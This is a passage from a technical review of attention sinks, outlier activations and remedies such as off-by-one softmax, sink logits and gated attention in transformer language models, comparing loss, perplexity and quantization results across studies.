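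Wang measured first-token sinks in six layers of gpt-oss, so Qiu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they also say that attention sinks are effectively gone from the model. If Qiu and colleagues are right about the activations, those sinks exist without massive activations.

### Why outlier dimensions remain

Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions do for normalization what a sink token does for softmax, and call them "residual sinks". If they are right, an empty slot in attention cannot be expected to remove these dimensions, because their function lies outside attention.

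RMSNorm, the normalization in most current models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Suppose a vector has 2,048 coordinates of typical size 1, and one of them grows to 100. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 2.4, so the other coordinates shrink to 0.41 of their former size. The large coordinate would be 41 after the division, but its learned scale can suppress it. Qiu and colleagues found scales of about 0.006 for outlier dimensions, compared with an average near 1. A scale of 0.006 reduces the large coordinate to about 0.25, so its main effect is to shrink the other coordinates that the next layer reads from that token.

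Linear attention is a good test of whether the sum-to-one constraint causes outliers, because it has no softmax and so no such constraint. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. The largest activation was about 6,000 with softmax attention and 510 with linear attention. Massive activations disappeared, but outlier dimensions remained, so the constraint cannot be the only cause of outlier dimensions.

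Changing the normalization had a much larger effect. The researchers replaced it with a function that treats each coordinate separately, so no coordinate can rescale the others, and the largest activation fell to 73. But the model trained only at a much lower learning rate, and its loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Limiting every activation to 100 made training diverge, and a limit of 1,000 raised the loss slightly, to 1.970.

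A model can keep the rescaling without the large values. In models with gated attention, which already had fewer outliers, Qiu and colleagues added a learned vector that multiplies the coordinates just before normalization, so a moderate value in the residual stream can have the effect of a large one. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. A small gate after the normalization lowered the largest activation further, to 430, and the loss to 1.951. These results are better evidence for the rescaling account than the clipping experiments, because clipping could also harm a model for other reasons.

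The account could also explain why, in the experiments by Kaul and colleagues, OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when normalization had one learned scale for the whole vector. The model can use a large coordinate to shrink the rest and then suppress it only if each coordinate has its own scale. With a single scale, the outlier would dominate the next layer's input. Kaul and colleagues' own explanation, that separate scales treat coordinates individually, predicts the same result, so we can't tell from these runs which is right.

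### Normalization and feed-forward layers in massive activations

Massive activations, too, depend on more than the softmax. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues show how one feed-forward layer in Llama 2 7B creates them. For the affected tokens, the layer behaves almost like a quadratic function. Its output in an outlier coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

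where $h$ is the token's normalized vector of $d$ coordinates, $s$ is a direction of length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Almost the same direction $s$ serves all the outlier coordinates, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Squaring makes the effect very selective. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between $s$ and an unrelated vector is typically about 0.016, so a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets an output about 3,300 times larger than an unrelated token does. This is why only a few tokens have massive activations.

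Training produces a feed-forward layer with this shape if later heads benefit from it. An empty slot removes one benefit, but the layer can still amplify. Qiu and colleagues weakened that ability directly by replacing SwiGLU with a variant that uses a sigmoid. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 1,300, while loss rose slightly, from 1.964 to 1.975.

According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a model can do without either massive activations or sinks, with no loss of performance. The two also changed separately when *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* added attention residuals to a hybrid model. The average largest value fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention on sinks rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.2%. Part of that fall is automatic, because a weighted average of earlier outputs cannot exceed the largest of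 them. In Luo and colleagues' converted models, attention residuals instead created outliers, so their effect is not settled.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears when one separates the extreme values at a few tokens from the large values at many.

| Study | Model | Change to attention | Extreme values at a few tokens | Large values at many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
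| Kaul and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama, up to 130M | Off-by-one softmax | Much smaller | Unchanged |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 | Off-by-one softmax | Still present | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 | Learned key and value | Gone | Not reported |
| *Systematic Outliers* | GPT-2 | Learned key and value | Gone | Not reported |
| Qiu and colleagues | gpt-oss | Sink logit | None | Present |
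| Qiu and colleagues | 2B | Linear attention | Gone | Present |

*Systematic Outliers* counts a value as an outlier only if it is more than 1,000 times the average magnitude. This threshold detects massive activations but misses most outlier dimensions. The paper's finding of no outliers and Kaul and colleagues' finding of many could therefore describe the same kind of model.

The distinction also helps explain why clipped softmax succeeded in BERT. Nearly all of BERT's outliers were at the tokens its heads used as sinks, so they were mostly of the kind that depends on abstention. In GPT-2 and Llama, a large share of the outliers is at ordinary tokens, where an easier way to abstain has little effect. BERT also normalizes the residual stream after every addition, whereas GPT-2 and Llama normalize only the copy that each layer reads, so a large value can persist through many layers more easily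 in GPT-2 and Llama.

The choice of measure can hide or exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a table holds 256 tokens with 768 coordinates each, all of typical size 1. If one coordinate of the first token is 7,000, the kurtosis of the whole table is about 195,000. If that coordinate is 7,000 at every token, the kurtosis is only about 766, although the table has 256 times as many outliers. Kaul and colleagues measure kurtosis one token at a time, which would give 766 at the first token and 3 elsewhere for the first table, and 766 at every token for the second. Bondarenko and colleagues and Weights & Biases used the kurtosis of a whole tensor, which is mainly sensitive to massive activations. Removing those could therefore make it fall steeply even if every outlier dimension stayed.

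The optimizer and normalization matter mainly for outlier dimensions, which came close to a normal distribution only in the runs that also changed the optimizer and simplified the normalization. They don't explain the results on massive activations, because the learned key and value removed those in GPT-2 without either of these changes.

Model size is the least understood factor. Off-by-one softmax has been tested on its own in an ordinary architecture only up to 130 million parameters, and massive activations in standard models grow steeply with size. In Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models, the average largest activation at the first token rose from 1,856 at 60 million parameters to 56,798 at 1.4 billion. gpt-oss is a large model without massive activations, but it has a learned sink logit instead of a fixed 1, so it isn't evidence that Miller's original version would work as well at that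 size.

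## Effects on perplexity, loss and long inputs

An empty slot in the softmax lowers a language model's loss slightly, by less than half a percent in the best controlled runs. This reduction is often smaller than the difference in loss between two training runs of the same model. The slot can matter much more on very long inputs, where a standard model may break down once software drops the first tokens from memory.

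### Loss in matched models

The most reliable figures come from Wang's GPT-2-style models. The table shows how much the sink logit lowered the loss for each of three seeds, with the mean and its standard error. Loss is in nats, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

| Parameters | Loss, standard softmax | Average gain from the sink logit | Gain for each seed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
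| 10M | 4.2119 | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0160, 0.0144, 0.0251 | 67.5 → 66.2 |
| 50M | 3.5399 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0070, 0.0061, 0.0072 | 34.5 → 34.2 |
| 124M | 3.3710 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0101, 0.0018, 0.0036 | 29.1 → 29.0 |
| 350M | 3.0293 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 | 0.0013, 0.0271, 0.0026 | 20.7 → 20.5 |

These gains are small compared with the 0.34 reduction in loss from enlarging the standard model from 124 million to 350 million parameters and training it on 3.6 times as much text.

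Wang also trained 10-million-parameter models with off-by-one softmax and with a sink token. Off-by-one softmax lowered the loss by 0.0160. The sink logit lowered it by a further 0.0025 on average and did better for all three seeds, so learning the slot's logit may help a little. The sink token lowered the loss by only 0.0025, with a standard error of 0.0041. Unlike an empty slot, a sink token can add something to the residual stream, and its poor result suggests that this difference matters.

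The gain shrank as models grew from 10 to 124 million parameters, even though heads put increasing weight on the slot. Wang attributes this to larger standard models getting better at imitating abstention, which leaves them less to gain from a built-in way to abstain. The shrinking value vectors of their first tokens are consistent with this explanation. The models also differed in how long they trained, and the smallest used texts half as long, so size may not be the only reason.

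Wang's gains are between 0.15% and 0.44% of the loss, about the same as in the Peking University models with up to 2 billion parameters. The improvement in perplexity that Kaul and colleagues measured with off-by-one softmax is also in this range.

A lower loss did not make Wang's 124-million-parameter models better at tasks. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 18.2% with standard softmax and 17.9% with the sink logit. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a text was 32.3% with standard softmax and 32.5% with the sink logit. Both differences are small enough to be noise. On Wikipedia text, which was not part of the training data, the sink logit lowered perplexity from 58.1 to 57.0.

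### Seed noise

In Wang's experiments, the random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training text, so models that differ only in their seed end up with slightly different losses. At 350 million parameters, the three standard models had losses from 3.0257 to 3.0338. This spread of 0.0081 is larger than the improvement from the sink logit at 50 or 124 million parameters.

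Comparing just one model of each kind, trained with unrelated seeds, could therefore be misleading. Depending on which two of Wang's 350-million-parameter runs were compared, the sink logit would have appeared to lower the loss by 0.0325 or raise it by 0.0068.

Wang reduces this problem by comparing only models that share a seed. This worked very well at 50 million parameters, where the three gains are nearly equal, but badly at 350 million, where one seed accounts for 87% of the total gain and the other two gains average 0.002.

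With only three seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side of the mean. It excludes zero at 10 and 50 million parameters but not at 124 or 350 million. Still, the model with the sink logit did better in all twelve pairs. If the sink logit had no effect, this would happen by chance once in 4,096 times. It very probably helps, but the size of the gain in the largest model is almost unknown. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about 34 pairs of runs at that size to reduce the standard error to 0.0025, its value at 124 million parameters. Each run took Wang 29 to 47 hours on a single graphics card.

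### Models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters

Small gains often disappear when someone else repeats the experiment. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus et al., 2021) compared many proposed changes to the transformer under the same conditions and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the exceptions were minor changes or had been developed in the codebase used for the comparison.

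Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated this kind of test at Tencent with newer modifications. They trained Llama-style models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each and scored them on twelve tasks. Three standard models with different seeds averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. They treat any gain below about 0.5 points as noise.

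The researchers tested 19 changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified model). Six appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no detectable difference. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 62%, so they also applied a stricter threshold. Only two improvements passed it. Training diverged in all three attempts to use one of them, a rearrangement of the normalization, at 3 billion parameters.

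Clipped softmax, off-by-one softmax and sink logits were not among the 19. The one improvement that passed both tests, however, is a close relative of clipped softmax. It is Softpick, which Zhao and colleagues implemented as

$$w_{ij}=\max\!\Big(0,\ a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight and $n$ the number of keys. This is almost the same as clipped softmax with an α of 1. Over three seeds, it raised the average task score from 48.3% to 49.2%, and at 3 billion parameters a single run gained about as much. If $n$ counts only the tokens visible from each position, the function is also identical to the fixed-offset version of Elastic-Softmax, which raised the loss by 0.05 in earlier runs. Zhao and colleagues instead found a slightly lower loss, 2.481 against 2.489. So exact zeros can help a causal model, but these experiments disagree about the effect on loss,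 and neither tested an empty slot.

The study also shows that a small difference in loss can mean little. Zhao and colleagues trained the same standard model on two brands of processor, and the losses differed by 0.015 nats, which is larger than three of Wang's four gains. The average task scores were nearly identical, at 48.20% and 48.21%.

Conversely, task performance can drop sharply even when loss rises only modestly. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered the average task score by 16 points. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 42% to almost zero. The likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues divided each sigmoid weight by the length of the text, which kept every weight in a 1,024-token text below 0.001 and made it hard for a head to look up one particular word. This is a fault of that version of sigmoid attention and isn't evidence against abstention,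 but it is a good reason to check task scores as well as loss when evaluating a sink logit.

*Affine-Scaled Attention*, from NAVER Cloud, reports both for sink logits in models of up to 3 billion parameters. It also describes off-by-one softmax but includes no model trained with it. The models were trained on 20 billion tokens of web text by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one. In the table, C4 is a different collection of web text, and accuracy is the average over six reasoning tasks.

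| Parameters | Softmax | Training loss | Perplexity on C4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Standard | 2.82 | 71.7 | 50.6% |
| | Sink logit | 2.83 | 81.5 | 50.8% |
| 1 billion | Standard | 2.73 | 61.9 | 56.7% |
| | Sink logit | 2.73 | 68.3 | 56.7% |
| 3 billion | Standard | 2.65 | 44.9 | 60.8% |
| | Sink logit | 2.65 | 48.5 | 61.6% |

Training loss hardly changed, and neither did accuracy, except for a gain of 0.8 points in the largest model. But perplexity on C4 rose by 8% to 14%, or 0.08 to 0.13 nats, which is many times larger than any of Wang's improvements. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Unfamiliar text alone is unlikely to be the reason, since Wang's sink-logit models did better than the standard ones on Wikipedia. The paper's analyses of attention used only ten C4 texts of about 1,000 tokens, and if the perplexities come from the same sample, they could be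 quite noisy. But the increase occurs at all three sizes, so it is worth testing again with several seeds and ordinary training.

In the same experiments, the average attention logit in the 3-billion-parameter models fell during training, and it fell further with a sink logit. This is some evidence that heads were moving weight to the slot.

### Dropping the first tokens from memory

A model that generates text caches the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the text. The simplest way to limit it is to keep only those of the most recent tokens, but this eventually removes the first token's vectors, and the attention sink with them.

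Suppose that the first token has a share $a$ of a head's weight. Removing it takes its exponential out of the softmax denominator, so every other weight grows:

$$w_j'=\frac{w_j}{1-a}$$

If the first token had 90% of the weight, removing it makes the other weights ten times as large. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a full-strength average of the remaining tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw in Llama-2-13B to this loss of most of the softmax denominator.

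Removing the initial tokens harms some models much more than others. Without them, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 on a collection of books, and MPT-7B had 460, but Falcon-7B had only 17.9. Restoring one token was enough for Falcon-7B (12.1), MPT-7B (15.0) and Pythia-12B (12.0). Llama-2-7B improved to 11.9 with one token, 10.5 with two and 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts don't all begin with the same one, though only Llama-2-7B clearly needed more than one among these four models.

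Xiao and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B-Chat a continuous stream of easy science questions. It answered 0.1% of them correctly when the cache held only recent tokens and 91.4% when the cache also held the first four tokens of the stream, about the same as the 91.3% it scored when asked one question at a time. Keeping the first four tokens prevents the collapse, but the model still can't use anything that has left the cache.

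Xiao and colleagues trained three 160-million-parameter models to test whether a built-in sink would make the initial tokens unnecessary. One used standard softmax, one used off-by-one softmax (their "Zero Sink"), and one had a learned sink token at the start of every training text. The table shows their perplexity on one book, with a total cache of 1,024 entries.

| Model | No initial entries kept | One | Two | Four |
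|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Off-by-one softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The extra entry apparently counts as the first of the initial entries. "One" would then mean keeping only the empty slot or the sink token, with no real tokens from the start of the text, and "none" would mean removing even the slot, which turns off-by-one softmax back into ordinary softmax. This reading would explain the very large figures in the first column, because heads put much more weight on a slot than they would on a first-token sink, so removing it does more harm. The slot can't be removed in normal use, because the 1 is part of the formula and never leaves the cache.

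When a model has lost all its real initial tokens, its perplexity is 54% above its usual level with standard softmax, 10% above it with off-by-one softmax, and no higher with the sink token. Off-by-one softmax prevents most of this increase in this small model. With four initial entries, all three models perform equally well.

The model with off-by-one softmax still needed some real initial tokens because, according to Xiao and colleagues, it continued to rely on them as sinks. MIT HAN Lab likewise infers that the model had several implicit sinks. The formula above shows why losing the initial tokens does less damage than in a standard model. Suppose a head gives 70% of its weight to the slot, 20% to the first token and 10% to recent tokens. When the first token disappears, the recent tokens' share rises to 12.5%. In a standard head with 90% on the first token, their share would rise from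 10% to 100%.

It is less clear why these sinks survived. The slot's fixed logit of 0 is a more likely reason than its value of zero, since a value of zero worked well with a learned key in the models of Gu and colleagues. Some heads may also have used the first tokens to broadcast a constant, which an empty slot cannot do.

The sink token worked well here but had a negligible effect on loss in Wang's 10-million-parameter models, where off-by-one softmax did much better. The best choice may depend on whether the aim is lower loss or a model that can safely discard the start of its input. Both results come from small models, and Xiao and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

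*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) points out that learned sinks require additional training, so keeping the first few tokens is the easier remedy for existing models.

Xiao and colleagues' experiment did not include sink logits. Dropping tokens from the cache can't remove a sink logit, but dropping the first token could still harm a model such as gpt-oss-20b, where some layers still attend to that token.

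### Models trained with short windows

When layers have short attention windows from the start of training, their heads never learn to depend on a distant first token, so the model does not collapse when that token leaves the window. But those heads also have no permanent sink. Xiaomi trained its test models on texts of 8,192 tokens, so in layers with a 128-token window, more than 98% of positions could not attend to the first token. In all of Wang's models, every position could attend to it.

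This probably explains why sink logits helped Xiaomi's models so much more than Wang's. Xiaomi writes in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that the logits "dramatically enhance" the performance of models with short windows.

Xiaomi also tested its models on long inputs, after training them further on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. One of the four tests, GSM-Infinite, measures reasoning over long texts, and the other three mainly require finding information in them.

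| Attention | GSM-Infinite | NoLiMa | RULER-32k | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer, no sink logit | 12.3 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, sink logit | 17.3 | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
| Mostly 512-token windows, sink logit | 17.2 | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

The model with 128-token windows matches or beats full attention on every test, although most of its layers see only a tiny part of the text. The model with 512-token windows also has sink logits but does much worse on the three retrieval tests, so sink logits alone do not make a model good at long inputs. Xiaomi suspects that very short windows split the work more clearly between layers, with the window layers handling nearby text and the full-attention layers handling distant text.

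How much the sink logit contributed to these results is unknown, because Xiaomi gives no long-input scores for short windows without it. It may also help only with short windows, since MiniMax saw no consistent improvement from it in a model that attends to selected blocks.

### Training stability

Papers on attention sinks use "stable" in two senses. When Xiao and colleagues call a model stable, they usually mean that its perplexity stays low while it reads a very long text. Training is stable when the loss falls smoothly, without sudden spikes. A built-in sink can clearly help keep perplexity low on long texts, but there is little evidence on whether it makes training more stable.

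Sink logits did not make training steadier for the models in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, which has the most direct measurements. It tracked the size of the gradient over the first 500 training steps. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of that size was 0.507 with standard softmax and 0.509 with a sink logit. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 1.983 with standard softmax and 1.988 with a sink logit. With the sink logit, the number of extreme spikes rose from 30 to 31 in the smaller model and from 28 to 35 in the larger one.

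Yet the same paper says that OpenAI's design "is reported to improve training stability", citing the gpt-oss model card. OpenAI published no comparison showing this. Xiaomi mentions stability, but as its reason for using full attention in the first layer.

The results for the other variants are mixed. All 17 of Wang's models with only an off-by-one softmax or a sink logit finished training. The Llama-style model from Weights & Biases diverged with a 1 added to the softmax denominator, but the trial was too limited to show that the added 1 was the cause. Xiao and colleagues report that a model trained with a sink token had a loss curve similar to the standard model's, and MIT HAN Lab later described its convergence as slightly better.

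None of these experiments used the NVIDIA researchers' method for testing clipped softmax, which was to raise the learning rate step by step until the models failed. That method could show whether an empty slot lets models tolerate higher learning rates.

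## Gating the head's output instead

An empty slot works as an implicit gate. It multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the tokens in view match the query. The main rival method, gated attention, computes such a number directly from the current token:

$$y_i'=\sigma(w\cdot x_i+c)\;y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the ordinary softmax output, $x_i$ is the token's residual-stream vector after normalization, and each head has its own learned $w$ and $c$.

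### Two ways to close a head

A learned gate can close a head whatever the keys are, whereas an empty slot closes it only when no key matches the query. Suppose that one of 128 tokens has a logit of 12 and the rest have 0. An empty slot with a sink logit of 4.85 leaves 99.9% of the weight on the tokens, so the head is fully active. A learned gate with an input of −4.6 would cut the head's output to 1% of its value. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that a closed gate makes the output vanish wherever the attention weight falls.

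The gate's setting also doesn't depend on the length of the text. A gate input of −4.6 has the same effect at the first position as at the 100,000th. With an empty slot, the tokens' logits must keep falling as the number of tokens grows to keep the head's output near zero.

The slot has an advantage over a learned gate when the decision to output nothing depends on the rest of the text. For example, a head may attend to earlier mentions of the same name. If there are none, no key matches and the weight goes to the slot. A learned gate can close in this case only if earlier layers have already recorded in $x_i$ that the name is new.

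Experiments with 7-billion-parameter models suggest that gates remove sinks better when they depend on context. In Sun and colleagues' *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, gates computed from the current residual-stream vector removed both sinks and massive activations, and perplexity hardly changed. Gates computed only from the token's position or its initial embedding left strong sinks. Sharing one gate per token across all heads also left more sinks than using separate gates.

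With a learned gate on a head's output, the attention weights still sum to one. But a nearly closed gate shrinks both the output and the gradient to the logits, so training puts little pressure on the head to form a sink. Readers therefore have to check the gate values, not just the attention map, to tell whether a head is active.

A gate needs a weight for every input coordinate, so it adds more parameters than a sink logit, which is one number per head. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) adds that the extra linear layer uses more activation memory during training.

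### The first gated attention

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed gated attention together with clipped softmax in 2023. They kept the gates small by giving each head's gate only 64 of the 768 coordinates as input. The gates added 780 parameters per layer to BERT-base, and across all layers they made up less than 0.009% of the model.

The gate worked on OPT-125m, where clipping had failed. Perplexity fell from 15.84 to 15.55, the maximum infinity norm from 340 to 8.7 and kurtosis from 1,778 to 18.9. As with clipping, these figures mix two changes, because only the gated model had weight decay on its normalization scales. The appendix allows a fairer comparison:

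| Attention | Weight decay on normalization scales | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| Gated | No | 15.50 | 35.8 | 59.0 | 16.25 |
| Standard | Yes | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.46 |
| Gated | Yes | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |

The gate's benefit holds up. In both pairs it lowers perplexity by more than 2% and the maximum norm about tenfold.

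Gating probably succeeded here because it works equally well at every position, while clipping cannot make a head output nothing at the start of a text. In BERT, which has no causal mask, clipping was slightly better. The best gated BERT had a perplexity of 4.45 and a W8A8 perplexity of 4.65, about 1% and 3% higher than with clipping.

The gate's starting value matters little within a wide range. A small BERT trained well with gates that started anywhere from 25% to 90% open, and the vision transformer did so with gates that started from 10% to 50% open. Gates that started almost fully open left the outliers in place, probably because the sigmoid's slope is small near 1, so the gate closes slowly. Gates that started almost closed made the model's predictions worse.

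Bondarenko and colleagues also trained two larger OPT models:

| Model | Attention | Perplexity | Maximum infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | Standard | 13.19 | 253 | 2,689 | 37.5 |
| | Gated | 13.01 | 65.4 | 261 | 14.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | Standard | 12.13 | 428 | 2,756 | 990 |
| | Gated | 12.21 | 67.2 | 444 | 29.95 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the gate prevented a complete collapse, but 8-bit storage still more than doubled perplexity. The gate also made full-precision perplexity slightly worse at this size. The maximum norm was almost the same in the gated 350m model, where 8-bit storage raised perplexity by only 1.4 points, so the norm would not have predicted the much larger increase at 1.3 billion.

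Gates can be added to a trained model, although Su and colleagues list the need to train from scratch as a limitation. Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned the published OPT-1.3B for 4,000 steps with new gates that started half open, and doubled the gate values so that the model's initial behaviour stayed about the same. Kurtosis was 665, compared with 2,086 after ordinary fine-tuning, and perplexity was 29.18 instead of 29.46. They also penalised large feed-forward outputs when fine-tuning the gated model, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement.

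### Gated attention in Qwen models

Gating attracted much more interest after *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it at a larger scale. The study, led by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants, most of them mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters (2.5 billion active per token) trained on 400 billion tokens. In the table, an "elementwise" gate has a separate value for each coordinate of the head's output. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

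| Change to attention | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 60.1 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Elementwise gate | 5.761 | 60.8 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Elementwise gate, same for all heads | 5.801 | 60.1 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Elementwise gate on the value vectors | 5.820 | 59.2 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Learned gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 59.0 | 36.4% | 471 |
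| Elementwise gate limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 60.1 | 45.1% | 892 |

One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and gives most of the benefit of the elementwise gate, which adds 201 million. Using those 201 million parameters for extra query heads instead reduced perplexity only to 5.953, so the elementwise gate's gain doesn't come from the added parameters alone.

The attention columns fit the abstention account well. Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate that depends on the current token and can close. Gating the value vectors removes most of the massive activations but leaves a large sink, which is further evidence that the two can exist separately.

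Abstention explains less of the improvement in perplexity. The gate in the last row cannot go below one half and leaves the sink as strong as before, yet this version achieves almost half of the full gain. Normalizing each head's output without a gate lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the full gain, even though it makes abstention harder by pushing every output toward the same length.

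Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of gating to nonlinearity. A head applies its value matrix and then its output matrix, and with nothing nonlinear in between, the two amount to a single linear map of limited rank. A gate or a normalization between them makes the combination more expressive. If this is right, we shouldn't expect an empty slot to match a gate's effect on perplexity, because it changes only the total attention weight and adds nothing between the two matrices.

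The gate also made training more stable. There is no comparable evidence for sink logits. Doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised the perplexity of a standard 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated version reached 7.33. In a longer run with larger batches, the standard model diverged at that rate and the gated one trained normally. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations make rounding errors less harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because limiting the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers to 300, or even 100, did not restore convergence.

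Gains were smaller in the model with the most training. After 3.5 trillion tokens, a gated 1.7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.13, against 6.18 for a standard model of the same size. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the two were almost level at 32,000 tokens, scoring 79.8 and 79.5, so sinks seem harmless within the trained length. After the researchers stretched the positional encoding to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard model 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly to a changed positional encoding, but did not test this directly.

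The study includes no model with off-by-one softmax, clipping or a sink logit, so it can't show whether a gate is better than an empty slot. StepFun's comparison of a gate with a learned sink comes closer to testing this, but it includes only one model of each kind.

Alibaba adopted the gate in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, according to Su and colleagues. Only a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers use full attention, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a model with so few of them can't spare their capacity for sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that the published evidence doesn't cover the architectures or text lengths now in use.

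Two later studies found effects in the same direction. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed models through training and found that the first token came to dominate in models without gates, but much less in models with them. *LT2* (2026) added gates to models with 1.3 billion parameters that run the same layers four times. The first-token sink grew stronger with each pass, and the gate gave a small but consistent improvement at the same parameter count.

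### Abstention and filtering

Wang offers another explanation of why gates do more than replace sinks. Models store more features in a vector than it has coordinates, so a value vector can contain content that is irrelevant to the head using it. An ordinary weighted average passes on all of this irrelevant content. Wang calls the ability to suppress it noise filtering, and tests this ability with value gates, which multiply each value vector by a number $g_j$ computed from that vector alone.

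A value gate changes both the mixture and its size. It turns each weight $a_{ij}$ into $g_j a_{ij}$, and the new weights add up to

$$Z_i=\sum_j g_j\,a_{ij}$$

Dividing the weights by $Z_i$ makes them sum to one again. The head therefore returns $Z_i$ times the weighted average given by these new weights.

Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gates of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then $Z_i$ is 0.55, and the first token's share of the remaining weight rises from 50% to 91%. A gate on the head's output would shrink all three contributions by the same factor. But $g_j$ is the same for every query, so a value gate cannot suppress a token for one query and keep it for another.

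Wang trained models with a sink logit, a value gate or both. The table shows how much each option lowered the loss, in nats, when the gate applied a learned linear function to the value vector.

| Parameters | Sink logit alone | Value gate alone | Both | Added by the gate to the sink logit | Gate's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0185 | 0.0113 | 0.0221 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| 50M | 0.0068 | 0.0094 | 0.0133 | 0.0065 | 49% |
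| 124M | 0.0052 | 0.0091 | 0.0106 | 0.0054 | 51% |
| 350M | 0.0103 | not trained | 0.0193 | 0.0089 | 46% |

Abstention accounts for most of the benefit in the smallest models and about half in the largest. A simpler gate, based only on the length of the value vector, gave no benefit beyond the sink logit's at 10 million parameters but contributed 45% of the total benefit at 350 million. The split at the largest size is very uncertain because most of the sink logit's gain came from one seed. In the other two seeds, filtering helped several times as much as abstention. The gate with the linear function improved on the sink logit in all twelve pairs of runs, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

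Wang's test with corrupted value vectors gives more direct evidence of filtering. At 124 million parameters, the length-gated model put 44% of its attention on the corrupted vectors, more than the standard model did. Yet at a moderate level of corruption, its loss rose by only 0.042, well under half of the standard model's increase. The model must have been suppressing the corrupted content rather than avoiding it. At twice that level of corruption, its loss rose by 4.40, compared with 2.63 for the standard model, because the added noise made the vectors long enough to pass the gate.

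Wang counts the shrinking factor $Z_i$ as part of filtering because the value vectors determine it, although it also makes the head's total output smaller. A gate that only redistributed the attention weights, without this factor, opened almost fully during training and brought no benefit. The value gate's advantage therefore depends on shrinking the output. Some of that advantage could come from abstention based on what the head reads, and the loss figures can't separate this from filtering.

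A value gate doesn't remove the sink by itself. At 124 million parameters, the model with the linear gate gave the first token 7.1% of its attention, slightly more than the standard model did. The token's value vector had a normal length, but the gate suppressed it. Qiu and colleagues also found that a large sink remained when they gated the value vectors.

### A value gate against a learned sink

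Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, compared a value gate directly with a learned sink. They followed the 2023 setup for BERT and OPT-125m. The OPT results were:

| Method | Perplexity | Kurtosis | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.95 | 2,177 | 43.8 |
| Extra learned tokens | 15.85 | 8,323 | 123.8 |
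| Learned sink | 15.92 | 22 | 17.3 |
| Gate computed from the residual stream | 15.65 | 102 | 16.8 |
| Gate computed from value vectors | 15.49 | 35 | 16.4 |

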